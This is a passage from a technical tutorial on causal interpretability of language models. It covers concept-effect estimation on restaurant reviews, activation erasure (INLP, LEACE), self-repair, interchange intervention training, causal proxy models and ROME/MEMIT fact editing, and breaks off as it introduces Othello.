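| Original | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Food made bad | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| True effect | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.18 |
| Estimated effect | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

Abraham and colleagues measure the error in three ways and average each over many pairs of reviews. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two effects, 0.32 in this example. The cosine distance compares only their directions, and it is 0 here because the estimate is half the true effect and so points the same way. Normdiff compares only their lengths and is also 0.32. If the estimate were the true effect with every sign reversed, normdiff would be 0 but the cosine distance would be 2, the maximum.

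Two simple baselines work without access to the network's internals. The matching baseline finds another real review with the aspects the rewrite should have, such as bad food, good decor and bad service, and uses the classifier's output on that review. The regression baseline, called S-Learner, predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels alone, then changes the food label and predicts again. Abraham and colleagues compared these baselines with several published explanation methods, most of which did worse than matching.

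### Removing a concept from the activations

One way to get an answer from inside the network is to remove a concept from its activations and see how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear probe to predict the concept, then deletes the direction that the probe uses. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

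h_new = h − (w · h) w

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product w · h is 2, so h_new is (0.8, −0.6). The product w · h_new is 0, as it would be for any other h, so this probe can no longer distinguish the edited vectors. Other directions may still carry the concept, so INLP trains a new probe on the edited vectors, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common value.

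Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, and checked how well BERT could still predict each word. It normally got 94 percent right, since the word itself was visible in the input. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random deletion (%) |
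|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92 | 62 | 90 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94 | 83 | 93 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85 | 94 | 94 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76 | 7 | 12 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than random deletion, so BERT seems to use it. Probes could also find the starts of phrases, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. The last row is weak evidence, because so few directions were left that random deletion was nearly as harmful.

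INLP can also delete other information that lies along the same directions. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so in that case INLP had removed more than the label.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the series of probes with a formula. It makes the smallest change to the activations that leaves them with no linear correlation with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, this takes at most one direction, after a suitable rescaling. If we know the concept's value Z for each input, the formula is especially simple:

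h_new = h − (Cov(h, Z) / Var(Z)) × (Z − average of Z)

Suppose half the reviews describe good food (Z = 1) and half describe bad food (Z = 0), and one coordinate averages 3 in the first group and 1 in the second. The ratio in the formula is then 2. The coordinate falls by 1 in every good-food review and rises by 1 in every bad-food review, so both groups average 2.

Removing the food concept from a review is also different from making the food bad. In this example, erasure moves a good-food review to the middle, while making it resemble a bad-food review would require subtracting 2. The two changes also affect ratings differently. The table gives the average change in stars, both in people's ratings and in BERT's predictions after training on these reviews.

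| Change in the food | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Good to not mentioned | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Good to bad | −1.84 | −1.90 |

Even a perfect erasure method would capture less than half of the change in BERT's predicted rating when the food becomes bad. INLP doesn't take the new value as an input, so its estimate is the same whether the food becomes bad or the review no longer mentions it.

Both methods remove only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may be able to use information that is encoded nonlinearly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task. Activations could have no overall correlation with food quality and still be correlated with it among, say, the four-star reviews.

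### When later layers compensate

Another problem with removal is self-repair, in which later layers make up for the missing part. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

The experiment measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. To find the layer's total effect, the experiment replaced its output with its output on another prompt, recomputed the later layers, and recorded how much the word's score changed. It repeated this with 15 replacement prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

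For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, even though later layers also lose an input that they might need. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. For example, removing a layer that had been adding 2.0 to the score would lower the score by only 0.6.

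McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which the repair is complete:

y = x + f, where x is normally equal to the input u, and f is 0 if x = u and u otherwise

If u is 5, then x is 5, f is 0 and y is 5. If we set x to 0, f becomes 5 and y is still 5. An experimenter who looked only at y would conclude that x does nothing, although x supplies all of y's value whenever we don't intervene.

This model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards having backups, so dropout can't explain the effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports self-repair in several model families after single attention heads were removed, on general text as well as factual prompts. The amount varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes the later layers overcorrected. Part of the repair came from the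 final normalisation step, which rescales the whole vector, and part from small groups of neurons.

A small change after erasing food quality from a middle layer therefore doesn't show that the layer had a small role. This objection applies less to the phrase-start result above, because Elazar and colleagues edited the last layer, after which little computation remained to compensate. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would explain the result.

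### Borrowing food quality from another review

An interchange intervention can ask about bad food directly, with a bad-food review as the source and the original review as the base.

If we paste the whole final vector, though, we get the classifier's output on the other review. When that review matches the original on service, ambiance and noise, this is the same as the matching baseline. To do better, we have to swap food quality and keep everything else from the original. This requires a part of the network that represents only food quality, which ordinary training doesn't encourage.

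### Training the correspondence in

DAS keeps the network fixed and searches for the right place. Interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced, chooses the place in advance and changes the network's weights until swaps there work:

1. Write a high-level model and assign each of its variables to a set of neurons.
2. Pick a base and a source input, and make the matching swap in both models.
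3. Treat the high-level model's output as the correct answer for the network, and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce this loss, usually together with the loss on the ordinary task.

A small network shows what this adds to ordinary training. It should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1:

- h1 = 0.45 × x1 + 0.05 × x2
- h2 = 0.05 × x1 + 0.50 × x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1

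A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs. In the high-level model, one variable copies x1 and the other copies x2, and we assign them to h1 and h2. If we swap the first variable with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the high-level model has two 1s and outputs "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.50, so the output is −0.05, or "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the IIA is 0.8125.

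One training step on this swap raises the x1-to-h1 weight to about 0.50 and the x2-to-h2 weight to about 0.55, and slightly changes the output weights and the constant. The same swap now gives about 0.13. All 32 swaps succeed, and the network is still right on every ordinary input.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. It can also be one when the loss is above zero, as the example shows, because an answer can be correct without having probability 1. But the guarantee applies to the network after training, so we can't use it to infer how the original network worked.

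### Causal proxy models

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used this kind of training to explain a classifier without altering it. They copied the classifier, N, and trained the copy, P, to predict how N would respond if a review were rewritten. The training target is N's own output on the rewritten review, so the method doesn't need a written algorithm for rating restaurants.

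They trained two versions of P. Both learn to give the same output as N on ordinary reviews. In the token version, the original review comes with an extra token that means, for example, "food becomes negative", and P learns to output what N outputs on the rewrite. The hidden-state version uses a swap:

1. Reserve 192 coordinates of one vector in BERT's tenth layer for each aspect. The four aspects fill all 768.
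2. Run P on any review with bad food and save the food coordinates.
3. Run P on the original review with those coordinates pasted in.
4. Adjust P's weights to bring its output closer to N's output on the rewritten review.

P's only information about the change in food comes from the pasted coordinates, so training pushes P to store what matters about food in those coordinates. An additional loss trains a probe to read each aspect from the coordinates assigned to that aspect. After training, P can estimate the effect of bad food on a new review that nobody has rewritten.

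The table compares errors for BERT, where lower is better. The proxies in the last two rows learned from human rewrites, while the one above them learned from pairs of real reviews that differed in one aspect label.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Regression on aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
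| INLP erasure | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Token proxy, real pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Token proxy, human rewrites | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state proxy, human rewrites | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

INLP estimated the direction of effects about as well as matching did, but it estimated their size worse than random guessing. The proxies did much better on all three measures. They were trained on data that the earlier methods lacked, but this explains only part of the gap, because the regression baseline barely improved when the rewrites were added to its training data.

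The token proxy is as accurate as the hidden-state proxy, so good predictions about bad food don't require a known place for food quality. The benefit of training with swaps is that it creates such a place. Wu and colleagues checked this by tracing which words affected the output through each set of coordinates, using a review that complains of loud music and praises the waiters and the pasta. With swap training, "loud" stood out for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" for service, although "delicious" wrongly counted towards service too. Training only the probes didn't produce this separation, so making an aspect easy to read from its coordinates wasn't enough to make the network use it there.

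The proxy's food coordinates don't show where the original classifier represents food quality, or whether it does so in one place. Using the proxy as the classifier could avoid this problem. BERT's hidden-state proxy scored 0.69 on the rating task (macro-F1, an average over the five ratings), compared with 0.70 for the original. For a GPT-2 classifier, the L2 error was 0.41 when the hidden-state proxy was used to explain the original and 0.36 when it was used to explain itself.

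Another simple method came close. Wu and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 rewrite each review and ran the classifier on the result, which gave an L2 error of 0.43 for the GPT-2 classifier.

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) uses interchange intervention training to get written explanations of classifiers that handle images and text. A language model writes the explanation, and a copy of the classifier's final part has to reach the same answer as the classifier from the language model's word scores, even after the values of randomly chosen neurons are swapped. This ties the scores to the classifier's behaviour, but they could carry the necessary information in a form that no reader would notice. The training therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation gives the real reason for the classifier's answer.

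### Newer tests of concept effects

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) found that rewriting texts with a language model worked very well on CEBaB, and better than matching. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *LIBERTy*, which uses a different kind of ground truth. They wrote explicit causal models for posts about symptoms, personal statements from job applicants, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. The causal model sets the concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into text. To change a text, they override one concept, recompute everything downstream of it, and regenerate the text with the same random values, story template and author details.

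In their model of job applications, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change both, whereas a CEBaB worker would have left both unchanged. The same issue arises when Paris's country is changed and its continent may need to change too, but here the researchers wrote the causal model, so they know which changes should follow.

The best method was a form of matching that judges similarity using a model trained on the task. Its error, averaged over the three CEBaB measures, was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for rewriting by a language model. Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well on CEBaB because people wrote the reference texts by editing, which language models imitate well. The same concern applies to proxies that learned from human rewrites, but their comparison does not include these proxies. However, their own texts are synthetic,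 and matching may benefit from drawing its candidates from the same generator.

They used LEACE only on the symptom posts, where a missing symptom is a meaningful value. Even there, its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method, though the LEACE average excludes GPT-4o.

*Compared to What?* (2026) questions whether a text edit has a single well-defined effect, since there are many ways to write that the food was bad and a model may react to the wording as well as the meaning. The paper therefore compares the effect of changing a concept with the effect of harmless rewording. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to generate texts meant to vary in only one respect. They find that simply comparing outcomes still gives a badly biased estimate, because other properties of the text vary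 too, and they correct for these statistically.

Effect estimates can also be used to check a model's explanations of its own behavior. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes concepts in a question, estimates how much each concept affects a language model's answer, and compares the estimates with the reasons in the model's explanation.

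## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

An interchange intervention lasts for one run, so we have to edit a language model's weights to make it answer every future question as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, then worked out how to rewrite a single weight matrix there.

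### Tracing a fact through the model

Their search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. **Clean run:** run the prompt normally and save every internal state.
2. **Corrupted run:** add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and let the model finish. It usually loses the answer.
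3. **Restored run:** repeat the corrupted run, but reset the state at one layer and one token to its clean value.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. Restoring that state alone then recovers about half of the probability lost to the noise.

This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied it to language models in 2020 to find neurons that contribute to biased assumptions about gender. In causal tracing, the cause is the noise and the mediator is the state we restore:

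- Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.89
- Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.44
- Direct effect = P(clean) − P(restored) = 0.45

The indirect effect passes through the mediator, and the direct effect passes through all other paths. (McGrath and colleagues instead used "direct effect" to mean what a layer's own output adds to the answer's score.) Meng and colleagues found direct effects noisy and uninformative, so they reported indirect ones. The indirect effects of different states can add up to more than the total effect, because a later state often carries the same information as an earlier one.

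In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single layer 15 state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states in the last layers near the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to output its answer there.

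At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also tried restoring a state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the effect of those states depends on MLP layers further up.

From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well.

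### An MLP layer as a key-value store

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns a token's vector into a list of activations k. The second, W, turns k into the layer's output, v = Wk. ROME treats W as a store of facts, in which the key k identifies the subject and the value v holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Eiffel Tower, it takes three steps:

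1. **Find the key, k\*.** Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower" after 50 different short openings, read k at the subject's last token each time, and take the average.
2. **Find the new value, v\*.** Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to search for an MLP output at that token that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty keeps its predictions for "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
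3. **Change W so that k\* produces v\*.**

Many changes to W would achieve the third step, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the other stored values least. Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the required change in the output, and let Δ be the change to W. We need Δk\* = r, and among all such Δ we want the smallest sum of ‖Δk‖² over the old keys. The solution is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the old keys

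Multiplying Δ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves r. Because Δ is one column times one row, it has rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit changes the layer's output only along r, by an amount that depends on the key. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the change for directions that are common among old keys. Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

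In a small example, the layer's keys and values each have two numbers. The first number in each value is a score for Paris and the second is a score for Rome. W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the layer initially places every subject in Paris. The old text mentions the Louvre four times and the Rodin Museum once, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

We want the tower's value to change from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so r = (−2, 2). Its key is (1, 1), so C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 1.25. Dividing gives the row (0.2, 0.8), and therefore

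```
 Δ  =  -0.4  -1.6        W + Δ  =  0.6  -0.6
        0.4   1.6                  0.4   1.6
```

| Subject | Key | Before | After the edit | After an edit that ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Louvre | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
| Rodin Museum | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 1.6) | (0, 1) |

The edited model correctly places the tower in Rome and the Louvre in Paris, but it also places the Rodin Museum in Rome. If the edit had ignored C, the model would have placed the Louvre there too. Real keys have thousands of coordinates and usually overlap less, but the edit can still affect any subject whose key resembles the tower's.

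To test for this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table shows results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For neighbours, which are similar subjects that share the original answer, the old answer should remain more probable. MEND is a separate network trained to predict weight changes.

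| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Rephrased prompt (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Of these methods, only ROME did well in all three columns. Its edits also affected longer texts. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan stayed much the same.

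### Thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. They put the new keys in the columns of a matrix K₁ and the required changes in output in the columns of R. The update to a layer is then

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the role of C, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count. Unlike ROME, this formula doesn't force each new fact to fit exactly. In the small example, if the new fact counts as much as one old mention, the tower's value moves only 56 percent of the way, to about (0.89, 1.11).

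MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state that the last token of the tower's name should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Because each edit changes the inputs of the layers above, MEMIT recomputes the activations before editing the next layer.

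Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 correct facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into GPT-J. The edited model got 96.7 percent of them right, and 89.7 percent when the question was rephrased. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model got only 21.0 percent right, less than the 26.4 percent before any editing. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 0.9 percent with ROME, but only to 26.6 percent with MEMIT.

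*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated MEMIT edits also damage GPT-J gradually. The model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse as edits accumulated, although later edits erased only about a third as many earlier ones with MEMIT as with ROME.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

Both methods edit early-to-middle layers because tracing, on average, locates facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether tracing also helps choose which layer to edit for a single fact. If it does, and tracing locates the tower's city in layer 17, then editing layer 17 should work better than editing layer 6.

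They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine different layers. For every fact and layer, they compared two fractions:

- Tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted)), for the correct answer
- Rewrite score = (P(after edit) − P(before edit)) / (1 − P(before edit)), for the new answer

At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

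ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so the contrast with the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 percent. There was also little variation left for tracing to explain. The high scores are still striking, because tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and editing other layers worked anyway. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, another model, another dataset, and scores based on rephrased prompts and neighbours.

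They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 percent of the variance. The clearest relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the same kind of input tracing uses.

One explanation is that where a fact is stored and where it can be overridden are different causal questions. Suppose the score for Paris is a + b, where normally a = 5 and b = 0. Tracing locates the fact entirely in a, because restoring b to its normal value changes nothing. But setting b to −10 removes Paris just as well as setting a to −5, since both edits lower the score to −5. Tracing tests only the value that a state normally takes, while ROME searches for any value that produces the new answer.

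Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and that some happen to do so, which resembles the earlier conjecture about middle layers. But they note that swapping layers in a transformer usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

A third possibility is that earlier layers produced the fact. Tracing restores the state at layer 15, which contains everything those layers have added, so a large effect there doesn't show that the weights of layer 15 produced the fact.

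Tracing still helped to show roughly where to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated it on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and on two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, tracing found a site in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The best layers to edit overlapped with this site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose them by trying different ranges.

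A successful edit therefore can't confirm an alignment map that places a fact in a particular layer. ROME would probably have worked at several other layers too.

### If the tower is in Rome, what else changes?

CounterFact mostly tests whether a model gives the new answer to the prompts that should get it and not to others. If the edit is an intervention on a model of the world, moving the tower should also change other facts that depend on its location.

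| Question about the tower | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | Italy |
| Which currency do I need for a ticket? | Euro | Euro |
| Can I walk there from the Louvre? | Yes | Not in a day |
| Which streets are nearby? | Streets in Paris | Depends on the site in Rome |
| How tall is it? | 330 metres | 330 metres |
| Why was it built? | For the 1889 World's Fair in Paris | Depends on how it came to be in Rome |

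We can't use the currency question to check whether the edit worked, because France and Italy both use the euro. It would be a useful test if the edit moved the tower to London. The last question has no single right answer, because "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could describe either of two interventions. If engineers moved the tower last year, its history is unchanged, but if it has always stood in Rome, someone must have built it for another reason.

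ROME's design also limits the effects of an edit. The new value appears only when the model computes a key similar to k\*, which normally requires the tower's name. A question such as "Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?" doesn't contain that name, so the edit probably won't affect the answer. Meng and colleagues note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. In causal terms, ROME changes one entry in a table indexed by subject rather than setting a location variable that all questions share.

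In 2024, Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests these consequences, or ripple effects, and found that rewriting a fact doesn't reliably update related ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to measure five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 63 percent of the related facts that should have changed did, but 65 percent of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

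An edit can also disturb facts with no obvious connection to it. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predict these ripple effects from the unedited model by comparing its activations for two facts at the last of the layers that tracing identifies. The more closely the two activation vectors point in the same direction, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the other.

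They collected 11,427 facts and tested 1,000 pairs in each of three models with five editing methods. The rank correlation between similarity and disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an older method based on gradients. But they chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which tends to raise correlations, so randomly chosen pairs might give lower ones.

### One request, many possible models

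In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that an edit request can't determine these consequences even in principle. The request gives a target for one text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome", but not for others, such as "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is". Infinitely many models fit the first text perfectly and complete the second in different ways. Which one we get depends on the original model and on details of the editing method, such as which layers it changes.

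An edit can satisfy the request to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome either by changing the tower's city or by making the model answer "Rome" whenever the tower comes up. Ye and colleagues edited three models and asked different questions about the same subjects. After MEMIT edits, the models gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70 to 75 percent of cases, up from 2 to 6 percent before editing. After ROME edits, they did so in 51 to 67 percent of cases.

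The step size in the search for the new value also matters. Many editing methods use the same large step and then shorten any vector that grows too long. In Llama 3.1, this still produced vectors with lengths far outside the normal range, which are clearly off-distribution activations. A much smaller step fixed the problem, and this change alone made MEMIT better than a version with extra constraints designed to prevent overfitting.

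The same edits looked far better when Ye and colleagues asked questions in an ordinary chat. Each question required combining the new fact with another fact the model had already learned. Another language model graded how consistent the answers were with the edit, and the table shows these grades converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Model | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
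| Mistral (7 billion) | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

For Qwen edited with ROME, 57 percent of answers got the top grade and 24 percent got the lowest, so the model usually either used the new fact fully or ignored it. In 81 percent of its correct answers, the model worked through the steps in order.

This may explain why the edits did so well. Once the model has written that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it can use its unedited knowledge to infer that the tower is in Italy. The edit only has to produce the first statement, and the model can then work out the consequences from its own text. That may be enough for someone who wants a chatbot with up-to-date facts, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that the edit changed an internal variable on which other answers depend.

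### Surface compliance

An edited model can also produce the new answer but reject it in a direct comparison with the old one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this surface compliance in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They used three recent editing methods to insert 1,000 facts into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one test the model had to write the answer, and in another it had to choose from options that included the old and new answers.

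| Editor | Writes the new answer (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit, which limits weight changes to directions that leave a sample of other keys unaffected, did about equally well on both tests. The other two greatly increased how often the model wrote the new answer, but had little effect on which option it chose. Some of this difference could come from the multiple-choice format, which requires the model to match an answer to an option as well as recall it. Gu and colleagues checked whether the order of the options and the wording of the prompt affected the results.

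With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as edits accumulated. When Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new facts with false ones and then inserted the first set again, the model chose the right answer 56.8 percent of the time, down from 79.4 percent after the first round. Making the opposite edit therefore doesn't restore the earlier model.

### The old fact is still there

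If ROME had overwritten the tower's location, "Paris" could not be recovered from the edited weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing what they were. They made 3,000 separate edits, such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They then trained a single mask, which sets the same small set of weights to zero in every edited matrix. They trained it to make the old answers more probable than the new ones while removing few weights and preserving the model's other behaviour.

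| Editor | Model | Weights removed from the edited layer (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0 | 79 |
| ROME | Qwen 2.5 | 15.3 | 68 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Qwen 2.5 | 7.9 | 70 |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. On a stricter test, the model's top prediction matched the original model's on 60 to 78 percent of unseen edits. The mask was the same for every fact, so it couldn't have supplied the different answers, and most of the information must still have been in the model.

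Holmov and colleagues think the edits work by outweighing the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times larger than normal, and later attention layers then strongly favoured the new answer. The later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the extra attention effect and left most of the MLP contributions unchanged. This fits the idea that editing a layer can override a fact that the layer doesn't store, and it could explain why related facts often fail to change.

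When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed. That seems too strong, because more than a third of the edits still worked, but ROME clearly relies heavily on these weights.

The edit also leaves a trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of ROME's update can help identify the edited layer, and how the edited matrix can reveal which relation the edit changed. Someone checking an open model for planted falsehoods could use these methods without the original model's answers.

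### Writing down the consequences in advance

Newer editors try to control ripple effects by planning for them. Huang and colleagues, whose measurements on GPT-J appear above, developed a method called Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO). Before changing any weights, it lists related facts that should change with the edit and others that should stay the same. It then chooses a new value vᵢ for the edited fact and for each fact that should change, by minimising

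Σ (−log P(new answerᵢ)) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum favours the new answers. The second keeps each value close to its old one, especially when its key resembles the key of a fact to be preserved (dᵢ measures this resemblance). The third keeps values similar when their keys are similar (as measured by sᵢⱼ), because one matrix can't easily send nearly identical keys to very different values. JNO rejects an edit if the chosen values don't produce the intended answers.

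On 839 requests from RippleEdits, JNO scored between 58 and 73 percent on three measures of whether related facts changed in Llama 3, compared with 37 to 58 percent for ROME. On two measures of whether other facts stayed the same, JNO scored 72 and 64 percent, and ROME scored 36 percent on both. All the editors received the same lists of related facts, so the lists can't explain the difference. JNO's check rejected 3.7 percent of the requests. Without the check, JNO still did better than every other method on four of these five measures and came a close second on the fifth.

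The lists come from logical rules and a language model's reasoning, not from the network being edited. In effect, they are a small high-level model of which facts depend on which. Huang and colleagues audited 200 requests from each of three datasets and found that about 90 percent of the lists had no errors or conflicts among the facts checked. For the Eiffel Tower, a list could change the country to Italy and keep the height the same, but someone would still have to decide whether the tower had moved to Rome or had always been there.

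## Changing a board square and a running total

The Eiffel Tower edits were hard to judge because nobody could say exactly what else should change. Games are easier because the rules determine which moves are legal on any board. If a network keeps track of the board and we change one square in its internal representation, we know which moves it should predict next.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares on the far side of the board.

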